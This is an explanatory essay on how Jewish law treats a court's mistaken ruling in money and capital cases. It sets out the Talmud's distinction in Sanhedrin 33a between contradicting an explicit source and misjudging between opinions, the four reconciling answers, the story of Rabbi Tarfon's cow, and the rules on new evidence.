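# When a mistaken ruling is reversed in Jewish law: contradicting explicit law and misjudging between opinions

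## Jewish courts, their sources, and the problem of a mistaken ruling

Jewish law, or halakhah, has rules for what happens when a court decides a dispute over money and then learns that it got the law wrong. Suppose a lender sues for a hundred silver coins, and a sabbatical year, which comes every seventh year, has ended since the loan was made. The end of that year cancels outstanding debts unless the lender has drawn up a document to preserve them, and this lender has not. The judge overlooks the rule and orders the borrower to pay, and the borrower does. A week later, a scholar shows the judge the rule in the Mishnah, the earliest compilation of rabbinic law.

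The court could now judge the case again and make the lender return the coins. Or it could let the ruling stand, which would leave the borrower a hundred coins poorer through no fault of his own and raise the question of whether the judge should compensate him. Jewish law takes both approaches, and the choice depends first on the kind of mistake the judge made.

The central text is the discussion of mistaken rulings in the *Babylonian Talmud*, Sanhedrin 33a. If a judge contradicted a settled, authoritative source, he made an explicit-law error (*ta'ut bi-devar mishnah*, literally an error "in a matter of Mishnah"), and the court reverses the ruling. If he followed one side of an undecided dispute while prevailing practice follows the other, he made a weighing error (*ta'ut be-shikul ha-da'at*), and the ruling stands.

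The judge in the loan case made an explicit-law error. He would have made a weighing error if the case had depended on a point that two sages of the Talmud dispute, with no verdict for either, and he had chosen the view that other judges do not follow.

The Talmud's basic statement about a ruling of that second sort is that "the ruling stands", but a good deal of later law qualifies this, and authorities disagree about how far it applies. Isaac Alfasi, the eleventh-century codifier, reversed many such rulings, and Rabbi Asher ben Yehiel (about 1250 to 1327), known as the Rosh, argued against him at length. All Daf's *When Must a Judge Pay for His Mistake?* summarises the debate. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Practice & Procedure* cites Maimonides' code and the Shulchan Arukh, two of the most influential codes, as allowing revision where a court did not know that the opposite opinion had become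 the practice "throughout the world".

### The sources a judge can overlook

Whether a judge has missed an explicit source depends on which sources exist and when they became fixed. Jewish tradition holds that God gave Moses a Written Law together with an oral interpretation of it, which scholars handed down until the rabbis put it into writing. Lamm and Kirschenbaum's *Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process* (1979) opens with a chronology of the texts, which supplies most of these dates:

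| Layer | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Torah | Biblical period | The Written Law, above all the Five Books of Moses |
| Mishnah | Compiled by Judah ha-Nasi, who died in 219 | Rulings and disputes of the early sages (Tannaim), in 63 tractates |
| Gemara | The following four centuries | Commentary and debate by later sages (Amoraim), in a Babylonian and a Palestinian version |
| Geonim | About 600 to 1050 | Rulings by the heads of the Babylonian academies |
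| Medieval authorities (Rishonim) | About 1050 to 1550 | Commentaries, codes and responsa, including the works of Alfasi, Maimonides (1135 to 1204) and the Rosh |
| Shulchan Arukh | Mid-sixteenth century | Joseph Karo's code, to which Moses Isserles added glosses |
| Later authorities (Acharonim) | About 1550 to the present | Commentaries on the codes, and further responsa |

The Talmud consists of the Mishnah and the Gemara. On its own, "the Talmud" means the Babylonian Talmud, which is fuller and carries more authority. Responsa are scholars' written answers to legal questions, many of which arose from real cases.

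The Talmud leaves many disputes unresolved, which is why judges can make weighing errors at all. The codifiers (*poskim*) Maimonides, Karo and Isserles, by contrast, generally state a binding rule. A dispute that was open in the year 500 may therefore look settled to a judge consulting the Shulchan Arukh, and the same wrong choice can look like a weighing error when measured against the Talmud and an explicit-law error when measured against the code. One of the main disputes in this area of law is how late a source can be and still count as explicit.

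### Who sits as judge

Mishnah Sanhedrin, available with a translation on Sefaria, opens with the rule that three judges hear money cases. It assigns capital cases to courts of twenty-three and a short list of national matters to the Great Sanhedrin of seventy-one in Jerusalem. Under a rule specific to capital cases, a court may reopen a verdict to acquit but not to convict. The distinction between contradicting explicit law and misjudging between opinions developed around money cases.

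The sages derived the number three from the law of deposits in Exodus 22. Rabbi Josiah counted three mentions of a judge there. Rabbi Jonathan discounted the opening mention, was left with two, and added a third judge because a court must have an odd number. Rav Aha son of Rav Ika gave a more practical explanation, recorded at folio 3a of the same tractate of the *Babylonian Talmud*. He held that biblical law allowed one person to try a case of debt, and that the sages required three to guard against market traders with no legal learning who set themselves up as judges. Even if three traders sat together, he thought, at least one of them would probably know some law.

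Under the procedure that Danby (1919) translates in *Tractate Sanhedrin*, each litigant chooses one judge for the court. Rabbi Meir has the litigants choose the third together, while the majority of sages leave that choice to the first two judges.

Three laymen can therefore form a valid court for an ordinary loan. An expert judge (*mumheh*), a man of recognised learning, may try such a case alone. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Judicial Branch*, the sages expressed reservations about this, based on the maxim that only God truly judges alone, and no litigant had to submit to a single judge against his will.

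A licence is authority that someone else grants a judge, as distinct from expertise, which depends on what he knows. Judges in the land of Israel originally received their licences through ordination, in a chain that tradition traced back to Moses. That practice ended around the middle of the fourth century. In Babylonia, the exilarch, the head of the Jewish community there, granted licences. According to a passage in the Posen Library's *The Exilarch and Rabbinic Judicial Authority* (2025), Rav and Samuel, two leading sages of the third century, advised anyone who wanted to judge without having to pay for his errors to obtain a licence from the exilarch.

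A licence could be limited by subject and by territory. When Rabbi Hiyya's nephews Rabbah bar Hana and Rav left Palestine for Babylonia, Judah ha-Nasi authorised both to rule on ritual law and money cases, but only Rabbah bar Hana to rule on blemished firstborn animals. Rabbah bar Hana later gave a mistaken judgment, and Rabbi Hiyya told him that he must compensate the injured party unless both litigants had accepted him as their judge. The sages inferred from this that his Palestinian licence did not protect him in Babylonia.

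Acceptance, the litigants' agreement to be judged by a particular person, could thus partly substitute for a licence. Mar Zutra, the son of Rav Nahman, tried a case alone and ruled wrongly. Rav Joseph likewise told him that he owed nothing if both parties had accepted him, and otherwise had to pay. A judge may have any one of these qualifications without the others. For example, a great scholar may lack a licence, and two neighbours may agree to be judged by a man who is no scholar.

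These courts had no regular system of appeal. Bleich (1993), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodic Literature*, finds no formal appeals process in any of the codes. A lower court could refer a doubtful question of law to the Great Sanhedrin, but it did so to help it decide the case. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Appeal* therefore describes the rehearing of a decided case by a higher court as "practically unknown to Jewish law". After the Sanhedrin was gone, no court in Babylonia gained general authority over the others. Some medieval and modern communities did set up courts of appeal, by local enactment or under government pressure.

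According to Washofsky's *Taking Precedent Seriously*, a court in the classical system reverses its own ruling when it learns that it erred. The borrower in the loan case would go back to the judge who ruled against him and show him the Mishnah. This is easier with a plain text than with an argument about which of two sages the judge should have followed.

### The parties, later judges, and the judge's own money

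"Is a mistaken ruling final?" can mean several things, and the answers do not move together.

Finality can mean that the matter is closed between this lender and this borrower, which lawyers call *res judicata*. In *Finality of Judgment*, Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht ask whether a judgment ever becomes irrevocable or always stays open to reconsideration, and, if it stays open, who may ask for a new hearing.

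In Jewish law, the next judge who hears a dispute over a similar loan generally need not decide it the same way, though a reader trained in English or American law may expect precedent to bind him. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's entry on the legal force of decided cases, the system does not recognise binding precedent as a principle. Menachem Elon, a leading scholar of the field whom Washofsky quotes, went further and held that binding precedent conflicts with the way Jewish law approaches decisions. A judge must rule on what he himself sees in the case. So a ruling can permanently settle a dispute for the two people who brought it without binding anyone else.

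Washofsky thinks scholars have overstated this independence, and the law of judicial error is part of his evidence. A judge commits a weighing error when he departs from the general practice of other judges on a point the Talmud left undecided. No single earlier ruling binds him, but a settled pattern of rulings makes his own a mistake. Only here do other courts' rulings bear directly on the two kinds of error. The distinction between them otherwise concerns the parties and the judge, and it does not resolve questions about precedent.

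Whether the judge must pay for his mistake matters most when the ruling stands. The borrower has then lost a hundred coins, and whether the judge owes them to him depends mainly on the judge's expertise, licence and acceptance by the litigants, and on whether the judge handed over the property himself. If the ruling is reversed and the lender returns the coins, the borrower has no loss left to claim.

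### Why a legal system might keep a wrong ruling

Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht argue in *Erroneous Rulings* that in talmudic law, a ruling's validity depends on whether it agrees with the law, as well as on the court's competence and procedure. In many other legal systems, a judgment that a competent court reached by the proper procedure is valid even if it is wrong in substance. The paper is mainly about a scholar who believes that the High Court in Jerusalem has erred, not about ordinary disputes such as one over a loan, but it describes a tension that any court faces. A legal system becomes unstable if people may disregard rulings they think are wrong, but it is stuck with its mistakes if it has no quick way to correct them.

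The winning party also has an argument for finality, which Bleich finds in the reading of Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator. When a judge announces that he has changed his mind, the winner can refuse to return the money because the judge may have been right before and be wrong now. This is a fair reply when the judge has changed his mind about which opinion carries more weight, since he may change it again. It seems much weaker when the judge cites a line of the Mishnah, though Bleich observes that a stubborn litigant could try it even then. The medieval commentators known as the Tosafists held that everyone in the Talmudic debate accepts reversal when a ruling contradicts explicit law.

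This reflects an old disagreement about whether a legal question has one right answer. Lamm and Kirschenbaum collect authorities on both sides and judge that the greater weight favours more than one valid solution. Their chief text is the story of an oven whose purity the sages disputed. Rabbi Eliezer called on miracles and then on a voice from heaven to support him, but the majority overruled him because the Torah "is not in heaven". If several answers can be valid, a judge who picks the less favoured side of an open dispute has stayed inside the law, which gives some reason to let his ruling stand. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Washofsky's account of the Talmudic rule, the ruling remains valid but the judge compensates the loser. He would owe no compensation if his answer were correct.

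The sages also worried about keeping credit available. They read biblical law as requiring the same searching examination of witnesses in money cases as in capital ones, but they waived it so as not to "bolt the door" against borrowers. Hadran's translation explains that lenders who found it too hard to prove a debt might stop lending to the poor. For the same reason, the sages let laymen try these cases. Someone then objected that if the aim was to make courts easy to use, lay judges who erred should be exempt from paying, as experts are. The reply was that this would bolt the door even more, because a lender who lost his money through an ignorant judge would have no remedy.

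The same worry can support finality, although the sages did not use it that way in this passage. A lender who wins in court but has to defend the judgment every time someone finds a contrary opinion is not much better off than one who could never prove the debt. The passage does establish that a lender needs some protection against a judge's mistakes, which either reversing the ruling or making the judge pay would provide. The Rosh argued against Alfasi that the sages' concern makes sense only if some mistaken rulings stand. If courts routinely reversed them, lenders would get their money back whether or not the judge was liable, and the sages would have had no reason to keep lay judges liable for the sake of lending.

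## The Talmudic passage: two conflicting texts and four ways to reconcile them

The borrower's two possible remedies, a new judgment and compensation from the judge, come from two passages of the Mishnah that contradict each other. The distinction between explicit-law errors and weighing errors began as one of four attempts to reconcile them.

Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:1 lists how money cases differ from capital cases. In Danby's translation, the arguments in a money case may open on either side, while those in a capital case must open with the argument for acquittal. A majority of one decides a money case either way, but a capital court needs a majority of two to convict. Judges may also reverse a money ruling in either direction, so that a man they exempted now has to pay, or a man they held liable does not. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.1* applies the reversal clause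 to new evidence. The sages of the Talmud took it to cover a judge's mistake about the law as well, which creates the conflict.

Mishnah Bekhorot 4:4 belongs to a tractate about firstborn animals, which an owner could use himself only if they had a blemish. If a non-expert inspected such an animal and had it slaughtered, the owner had to bury the carcass and the inspector had to reimburse him. Under the next clause, if a judge exempts a liable party, charges an innocent one, or calls pure things impure or impure things pure, his decision stands and he pays for the loss himself. A judge the court recognises as an expert does not have to pay.

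The English translation in *Bekhorot 4:4*, from the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, has "[an unauthorized judge]" as the subject of that clause. The translator added the bracketed words because the Hebrew does not specify what kind of judge made the mistake. The addition has some basis, since the preceding clause is about an inspector who was not an expert. But the sages of the Talmud disagreed about which kind of judge the clause means, and the translation follows the view of one of them.

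Four Babylonian sages, all active around the year 300, proposed ways to assign each text to its own circumstances:

| Sage | The court reverses the ruling if | The ruling stands if | Difficulty raised in the Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rav Yosef | The judge was an expert | The judge was not an expert | The expert's exemption from paying would have no purpose |
| Rav Nahman | A court greater in wisdom and number exists | No such court exists | None |
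| Rav Sheshet, citing Rav Asi | The judge contradicted an explicit source | The judge misjudged between opinions | Rabbi Akiva's reply to Rabbi Tarfon about a cow |
| Rav Hisda | The judge only announced the ruling | The judge carried it out by hand | A judge who exempts a defendant hands nothing over |

Only Rav Sheshet looked at what the judge got wrong. The other three looked at who he was, which other courts existed, or what he did after ruling. Ben Menahem (2023), in *Dworcules, Jewish Law, and the Doctrine of Legal Error*, accordingly argues that the Talmudic doctrine of judicial error rests mainly on a procedural test, whether the judge was learned or a layman. This fairly describes the Bekhorot text, which mentions the judge's standing but not kinds of mistake. It fits poorly with Rav Sheshet's answer, which is the source of the distinction between the two kinds of error.

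### The judge's standing and the existence of a greater court

Rav Yosef, the Rav Joseph whom Mar Zutra consulted about his own mistaken ruling, applied the Sanhedrin text to experts and the Bekhorot text to everyone else. On his reading, an expert can take back a mistaken ruling, but a layman cannot and has to pay for the mistake.

It seems strange that the better judge's ruling should be less final. The Rosh, who used part of Rav Yosef's answer in his own account of the law, gave a reason. As Dafyomi.co.il's *When Do We Retract a Verdict?* summarises it, a man without expertise who pushed himself forward to judge deserves to have his ruling stand and to pay for the damage. This justifies charging the judge, but it explains less well why the winner should keep money he was not legally owed.

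The objection to Rav Yosef comes from the next line of Bekhorot, which exempts experts from paying. If the court could reverse an expert's ruling, the loser would recover his property, and the expert would owe nothing and need no exemption. The line therefore implies that an expert's mistaken ruling also stands, which is the opposite of what Rav Yosef needed. The Talmud records no reply from him.

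Rav Nahman's answer avoids this problem. He held that the ruling is reversed if there is another court "greater in wisdom and number" and stands if there is none. Both texts can then be about experts. In Bekhorot, no greater court is available, so the expert's ruling stands, and the exemption frees him from a payment he would otherwise owe. Sefaria's translation takes "number" to mean the number of students.

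The notes to the English *Babylonian Talmud* compare the greater court to a court of appeal "in a sense", and suggest that without one, a party who benefits from the ruling can oppose any attempt to change it. The winner can argue that a judge who has changed his mind may have been right the first time. A court of clearly higher standing can overrule that argument, but the original judge has only his second opinion to set against his first.

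Nobody in the passage objects to Rav Nahman's answer, but it has an awkward result. Two borrowers could each lose a hundred coins through the same mistake, and only one would get his money back, because a greater court happened to sit in his region. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the procedure that *Taking Precedent Seriously* describes, in which the court that erred corrects itself.

### The kind of error, and Rabbi Tarfon's cow

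Rav Sheshet applied the Sanhedrin text to a judge who erred "in a matter of Mishnah" and the Bekhorot text to one who erred in weighing opinions, citing a tradition from Rav Asi that a court reverses the first kind of ruling but not the second. Two later exchanges, which the editors of the Talmud placed directly after his answer, clarify these two categories. Ravina asked Rav Ashi how recent a source could be and still count as explicit, and Rav Pappa defined a weighing error.

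His answer also gives the expert's exemption a purpose. When an expert judge misjudges between two opinions, the ruling stands, and the judge is exempt from compensating whoever lost money by it.

Rav Hamnuna objected, citing a story that follows in the same Mishnah in Bekhorot. Someone had cut out the womb of a cow belonging to the household of Menahem. The owner asked Rabbi Tarfon, a leading sage of the generation after the Temple was destroyed in the year 70, whether he could eat the animal. Rabbi Tarfon ruled that it was a *tereifah*, an animal that Jews may not eat because it has an injury that will kill it within twelve months. The cow was then fed to dogs.

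The case then came before the sages at Yavneh, where the rabbinic leadership had gathered after Jerusalem fell. They permitted such animals because a physician named Theodos, or Todos, testified that the people of Alexandria in Egypt cut out the womb of every cow and sow before it left the city. The Alexandrians had exceptional breeds and did not want anyone else to raise them. Since the exported animals lived for years, the operation could not be a fatal injury, and the owner could have eaten his cow.

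Rabbi Tarfon expected to have to sell his donkey to compensate the owner, and said, "Thy ass is gone, Tarfon!" Rabbi Akiva told him he owed nothing, because a publicly recognised expert is exempt from paying.

Rav Hamnuna treated Rabbi Tarfon's mistake as one of law, though it looks at first like one of fact. Rabbi Tarfon was wrong about what happens to cows after an operation, and a physician corrected him. But a Mishnah in tractate Hullin permits an animal that has lost its womb, so in Rav Hamnuna's view Rabbi Tarfon had contradicted an explicit source.

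This seems anachronistic, since Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah about a century after Rabbi Tarfon, but less so if "Mishnah" here means an established teaching rather than the finished book. David (2014), in *Error and Tolerance*, reports the accepted view that the word meant "teaching" in general before it became the name of a particular collection.

Rav Hamnuna then argued from what Rabbi Akiva did not say. If Rav Sheshet was right, it would have been enough for Rabbi Akiva to tell Rabbi Tarfon that his ruling on the cow contradicted a Mishnah and was therefore void. Instead, Rabbi Akiva relied on Rabbi Tarfon's status as an expert. He would have needed to do that only if the ruling stood, and if a ruling stands even against an explicit source, Rav Sheshet's distinction fails.

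The editors reply that Rabbi Akiva was making two points. First, Rabbi Tarfon had erred in a matter of Mishnah, and a judge takes back such a ruling. Second, even if he had erred in weighing opinions, he was an expert and therefore exempt. On this reading, Rabbi Tarfon did not have to pay for either kind of mistake, so Rabbi Akiva did not have to decide between them.

The reply reconciles Rav Sheshet's view with the story, but it does not make the story evidence for that view. The only ground Rabbi Akiva gives in the Mishnah is expertise. The editors added the other ground, and a reader who did not already accept Rav Sheshet's distinction would have no reason to find it in Rabbi Akiva's words.

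Another sage, Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak, asked Rava why the story was relevant, since the dogs had eaten the cow and reversing Rabbi Tarfon's ruling could not bring it back. Rava answered that Rav Hamnuna's point concerned the ruling's validity, not the return of the cow. If the ruling was void, Rabbi Tarfon would have "done nothing" had the cow still been alive, and its death could not make him liable. But if the ruling stood, his fear about the donkey made sense, and so did Rabbi Akiva's appeal to Rabbi Tarfon's expertise.

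Rava gives the passage's fullest account of what it means for a ruling to be void. The ruling never had any force, not just from the day the court discovers the mistake, even if its effects are permanent. According to the notes to the *Babylonian Talmud*, it follows that Rabbi Tarfon did not personally throw the cow to the dogs, and that it was the owner's misfortune to have followed his ruling.

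This result is hard on the owner of the cow, who gets nothing from anyone, partly because the judge's mistake was plain. The borrower in the loan case gets his coins back because the lender still has them. The argument also depends on who fed the dogs. In the Hebrew text of the Mishnah, Rabbi Tarfon feeds them, but in Sefaria's version the owner does so in reliance on the ruling, and in the English *Babylonian Talmud* Rabbi Tarfon orders it. If Rabbi Tarfon fed them himself, it is much harder to maintain that he did nothing.

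Two medieval commentators disagreed about whether people should recognise that a ruling against an explicit source is mistaken. According to Dafyomi.co.il, Zerahiah ha-Levi, the twelfth-century author of *Sefer ha-Ma'or*, wrote that such a ruling is so completely mistaken that the person who asked should not have relied on it. Nahmanides rejected this in the following century. He pointed out that explicit sources include a large body of rabbinic literature, which not everyone knows in full, and that women and children who had never studied the law could not be expected to recognise a bad ruling. His objection is persuasive, because a person whose property depends on a ruling may not see an error that is obvious to a scholar with the source in front of him. The ruling must therefore be void because it conflicts with the source, not because the litigant was careless.

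### The judge who carries out his own ruling

Rav Hisda distinguishes the two texts by whether the judge transferred the property himself. In the Bekhorot text, the judge took property from one party and gave it to the other, so the transfer stands and the judge compensates the party who lost it. In the Sanhedrin text, the judge only announced his decision and left the parties to act on it, so the court can judge the case again. A borrower who counted out the hundred coins himself would therefore get them back, but if the judge took the purse from him and gave it to the lender, the lender would keep it and the borrower would have a claim against the judge.

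The same idea appears in the Talmud's discussion of the Bekhorot text, where it helps explain why the judge must pay. According to Dafyomi.co.il's outline, a judge who only speaks causes a loss indirectly, and not every sage imposed payment for indirect damage (*garmi*). Someone suggested that the Mishnah follows Rabbi Meir, who did impose it. Rabbi Ilai replied that every sage could accept the Mishnah, because the judge in question had transferred the property himself. This is a good reason to make such a judge pay, but neither discussion explains why his handling of the property should also prevent the court from returning it.

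The editors had another difficulty with Rav Hisda's answer. It works when a judge wrongly charges an innocent party, since the judge can take the party's money and hand it over. But Bekhorot also covers a judge who wrongly exempts a party who owes money. That judge says "you are exempt" and nothing changes hands. To defend the answer, the editors proposed that these words count as a transfer by hand. Sefaria explains that an exemption needs no further action because the defendant already has the money and the judge's words confirm that he can keep it.

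This created a worse problem with the Sanhedrin text, which allows a court to reverse a ruling both from liable to exempt and from exempt to liable. If every exemption counts as a transfer by hand, and no court can reverse a transfer by hand, then no court can ever reverse an exemption, and half of the Sanhedrin rule never applies.

The editors tried reading the two directions as one. In a money case, any ruling for one party is a ruling against the other, so "for exemption and for liability" might describe a single reversal from the two parties' points of view. But the next clause of the Mishnah uses the same words about capital cases, where this reading fails. It would mean that a court may overturn a conviction only when this harms nobody else. The only person it could harm was the avenger of blood, the murder victim's nearest relative, who had a duty to pursue the killer and would lose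 his chance if the court acquitted. The editors dismissed the suggestion because a court cannot execute a man to spare an avenger's feelings. They added that the Mishnah's wording, "both ... and", plainly describes two reversals, and left the matter as a difficulty.

Ravina solved it by finding a case in which a judge both exempts a defendant and moves property. A lender is holding the borrower's cloak as a pledge, or security for the debt. The judge wrongly rules that the borrower owes nothing and returns the cloak to him, so he has exempted a liable party by hand. With this case, the editors no longer needed to treat the words "you are exempt" alone as a transfer. A court can therefore reverse an exemption that a judge has only spoken, and the rule in Sanhedrin can apply in both directions.

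The Talmud explains the purity rulings in Bekhorot in the same way. A judge who wrongly called produce impure made it so by touching it with a dead creeping animal, which transmits impurity. Rashi, whose commentary appears in the Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin Daf 33b*, says the judge threw the animal onto the produce to remove any doubt. A judge who wrongly called produce pure mixed it with the rest of the owner's stock and made all of it impure.

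The Tosafists recorded an objection from a Rabbi Ephraim that this judge did not mean to do any damage, and under a rule in tractate Gittin, a person who accidentally makes someone else's produce impure does not pay. The Tosafists answered that the law treats the judge as if he had acted deliberately. A judge does not need to handle the goods, so if he chooses to, he bears the risk of being wrong. This is probably the best defence of Rav Hisda's test, though it again supports making the judge pay and does not support leaving the property where he put it.

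Later authorities did not have to choose a single answer out of the four. Alfasi, for example, combined Rav Hisda's with Rav Sheshet's.

### Acquittals, and mistakes that even a Sadducee would recognise

The sages derived the rule that a court in a capital case reopens convictions but not acquittals from Exodus 23:7, which forbids killing "the innocent and the righteous". A convicted man may still be innocent, so the judges bring him back if anyone has something to say in his favour as he leaves the court. An acquitted man is "righteous" because a court has found him so, and they do not bring him back. Rashi adds that he counts as righteous even if he is not in fact innocent.

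Rav Sheshet extended the rule to people facing exile for accidental killing and to those facing lashes. He used verbal analogy, a method that carries a rule from one law to another because both use the same word. The word "murderer" links exile to the capital cases, and "wicked" links lashes to them. The rule is reversed for a person who enticed others to worship idols. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 33* explains that the court brings him back to convict him, but not to acquit him, because Deuteronomy 13 commands the people not to spare him.

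Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century sage in the land of Israel, limited the protection of acquittals to cases where the court erred in a matter that the Sadducees do not accept. The Sadducees were a Jewish party of the Second Temple period who followed the written Torah and rejected the rabbis' oral tradition. If a court acquits someone by contradicting a law that even they accept, it has contradicted the text of Scripture, and the acquittal does not count. Rabbi Yohanan said of such a mistake, "go back to school and learn it". Rashi explains that schoolchildren know the ruling is worthless.

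His student Rabbi Hiyya bar Abba asked about a court that wrongly acquitted in a case of adultery. Rashi explains that he asked because adultery seemed to leave no room for the errors possible in a murder trial, where judges can go wrong on many points that Scripture does not spell out. They may decide that the stone was too small to kill, or that a warning to the killer was invalid because it came from the victim and not from witnesses. The eleventh-century commentator Rabbenu Hananel instead says the court convicted the man and acquitted the woman, perhaps because Leviticus 18:20 addresses only the man, although Leviticus 20:10 explicitly condemns both.

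Rabbi Yohanan answered with a proverb: "While thy fire is burning, go, cut thy pumpkin and roast it." He meant that Rabbi Hiyya should have applied the principle he had just learned, under which the court reverses the acquittal. Rabbi Abbahu reported Rabbi Yohanan's example of an acquittal in a sexual case that does stand, in which the court acquitted because the couple had anal intercourse. The rabbis counted this as adultery, but they derived the rule by interpreting a verse, and a Sadducee could reject the interpretation.

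The Steinsaltz Center's text of Rashi defines a matter that the Sadducees do not accept as one that appears in the Mishnah or in the words of the Amoraim but not explicitly in the Torah. This shows how capital cases differ from money cases. A judge's ruling on a loan is void if it contradicts the Mishnah, because that is an explicit-law error, but an acquittal in a capital case stands even when it contradicts the Mishnah just as clearly.

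Whether an error is obvious therefore depends on the sources it is judged against, and the sages chose those sources according to what a reversal would do. In a money case, one party loses whether or not the court corrects itself. If the lender returns the coins, he gives up money he should never have had, and if he keeps them, the borrower is poorer. In a capital case there is no opposing litigant, as the editors recognised when they dismissed the avenger's claim, and reopening an acquittal may lead to a man's death. The sages therefore required a plainer mistake to reverse an acquittal than to reverse a money judgment, and accepted that more wrong acquittals than wrong money judgments would stand.

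The exception for Scripture must also be consistent with the verse that protects anyone a court has found righteous. *Sanhedrin 33a-b*, a short commentary that the Steinsaltz website published in 2017, explains that a ruling against the plain text of the Torah has no basis in Jewish law. If so, no court has yet found the acquitted man righteous, and the verse does not protect him from a new trial. Rava reasons the same way about the debt in the case of the cow.

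The Sadducee test also appears in tractate Horayot, which discusses when a high court's mistaken ruling requires a communal sin offering. Hadran's *Horayot 4* connects that offering with a ruling that uproots only part of a commandment. Samuel, the third-century Babylonian sage, added that the court must have erred in something the Sadducees do not accept. David counts three ways the Talmudic sages separated tolerable from intolerable errors, and calls them substantive, conventional and scholastic. "Scholastic" suits Rav Sheshet's distinction, which measures a ruling against what the sages taught. The Sadducee test is closer to "conventional", because it depends on what two hostile parties both accept.

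That makes it stricter than asking whether the court's own school considers a point settled, but some doubt remains. The Tosafists noticed that in the Horayot discussion, the Sadducees seem to accept the rule about anal intercourse, since the rabbis based it on a phrase in Leviticus. They reconciled the two passages by limiting Rabbi Abbahu's example to the initial stage of the act.

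## First check: is the complaint about a mistake of law by a valid court?

Rav Sheshet's distinction applies when a court with authority over the parties got the law wrong. A litigant who wants his case reopened may instead have found a receipt, learned that his judge had no authority to hear the case, or come to regret a settlement he made only because of the judge's order. Jewish law has a separate rule for each of these complaints, and a litigant with a new receipt or an unqualified judge can succeed even if the ruling stated the law correctly.

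### New evidence

Mishnah Sanhedrin 3:8 allows a litigant to overturn a money judgment whenever he brings proof. In the translation in Hadran's *Sanhedrin 31*, the majority of sages and Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel then disagree about deadlines and about a litigant's statement that he has no evidence.

Suppose a litigant has thirty days to bring all his proofs and finds one on the fortieth. The sages refuse it, but Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel asks what he should have done if he searched for thirty days and found nothing. They also disagree when the court asks a litigant for witnesses or proof, he answers that he has none, and he later produces some. The sages treat this evidence as worthless, while Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel asks what he could have done if he did not know about it. Both sides reject evidence from a litigant who calls for witnesses or pulls a document from his belt only when he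 sees that he is about to lose. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin*, the court suspects him of lying because he could have used the evidence earlier.

The Talmud follows Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel on deadlines and the sages on the litigant's statement. The court may therefore rule once a deadline passes, but the deadline does not bar later evidence. The Shulchan Arukh likewise gives a litigant thirty days to produce witnesses, after which the court issues its verdict and he must pay. Witnesses who come later can still overturn that verdict, according to Sefaria's text of the chapter on time for producing evidence.

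A court that rejects late evidence has made a mistake of law. Rabbah bar Rav Huna said that the law on deadlines follows Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel and does not follow the sages. The editors of the Talmud asked why he needed to add the second half. They answered that without it, someone might let a ruling stand once a court had followed the sages, when in fact "we send the case back to court".

A litigant who tells the court he has no evidence generally cannot bring any later, but there are exceptions. A boy once told Rav Nahman that he had neither witnesses nor proof, and Rav Nahman ruled against him. The boy left crying, and some people who heard him said they knew about his father's affairs. Rav Nahman accepted that even the sages would hear them, because a child does not know his father's business. Rabbi Yohanan, in the version that Rav Shmuel bar Yehuda brought to Babylonia, also admitted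 witnesses who arrive from overseas and documents from a father's saddlebag, which someone else had been keeping.

Levi's Hebrew study *Suspicion of Lying and a Litigant's Admission* (2021) discusses two possible reasons for barring new evidence. Either the court suspects that the evidence is false, or it holds the litigant to his own admission that no evidence exists. The reasons lead to different results when witnesses arrive from abroad, because their arrival removes much of the suspicion but does not cancel the admission.

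In Maimonides' code, cited here from Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, The Sanhedrin and the Penalties within Their Jurisdiction*, a litigant who said "I have no witnesses" may explain that he meant none were available to him. But he cannot reopen the case if he said that he had no witnesses at all, here or overseas, and no document in his own hands or anyone else's.

A column in the *Jewish Press* (2015) applies these rules to a Mr. Shemtov, who tells a court that he has no more proof that he paid a debt. He loses and pays the judgment. A year later, his parents' lawyer finds a file with receipts. Mr. Shemtov can reopen the case because someone else was holding the receipts, even though the court had set a deadline and he had already paid the judgment. The column contrasts this with secular law, which admits new evidence only if the litigant could not have found it earlier through due diligence.

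The parties can close the case by agreement, using a *kinyan*, a formal act (such as taking hold of a cloth) that makes an undertaking binding. Joshua Falk, an early commentator on the Shulchan Arukh whom the column cites, held that a court cannot set a final date for claims on its own authority, but a litigant can forfeit later claims by a kinyan. Maimonides also treats a similar agreement as binding: a litigant loses his claim if he fails to appear and swear on a set day, unless circumstances beyond his control kept him away.

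Modern courts can reach the same result through an arbitration agreement. In a case that Yeshiva.co summarises, a defendant told an Israeli rabbinical court that he had proof of the plaintiff's deceit, but more than thirty days had passed since a partial ruling. The judges agreed that Jewish law would allow the proof at any time, but they followed the appeal procedure in the agreement because the state enforces their rulings only under its arbitration law.

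Scholars have often concluded from the Mishnah's rule that Jewish law does not recognize finality. In *On the Question of Finality in Jewish Law* (in Hebrew), Kinan disputes this for the earliest period, arguing that under the first rabbinic sources new evidence could upset interim conclusions during a case but not a final judgment. If he is right, the rule in the codes developed later, but a court would still apply it, since Maimonides explicitly extends it to cases that have ended.

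### "New evidence" in the translation of folio 33a

Readers who use the English translation on Sefaria can easily confuse the Talmud's discussion of mistaken judges with the law of new evidence. The translation adds "if new evidence arises," which has no equivalent in the Hebrew, to the rule that a court may reverse a money ruling, and repeats the phrase at least eight times in the passage.

The addition makes Rav Sheshet's answer odd, because the court would judge a case again "if new evidence arises" when the judge had forgotten an explicit ruling in the Mishnah. Someone can correct that mistake by showing him the Mishnah, without a new witness. The other three sages' answers also depend on the judge or on which other courts exist, and neither matters when a missing receipt is found.

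Someone relying on the translation could tell the borrower in the sabbatical-year case that he has no remedy because the facts have not changed. The same person could tell Mr. Shemtov to prove that the court overlooked an explicit source. Mr. Shemtov could not do so, because the judges had ruled correctly on the evidence they had.

### Rulings by someone who was not a judge

Maimonides excludes some rulings from the law of judicial error altogether. If a man is not an expert and the litigants did not accept him, Maimonides classes him with strongmen who impose their will, even if he holds a licence. His ruling has no force whether it was right or wrong, and either party may take the dispute to a proper court. (He also answers for the losses he causes, as anyone who damages property does.)

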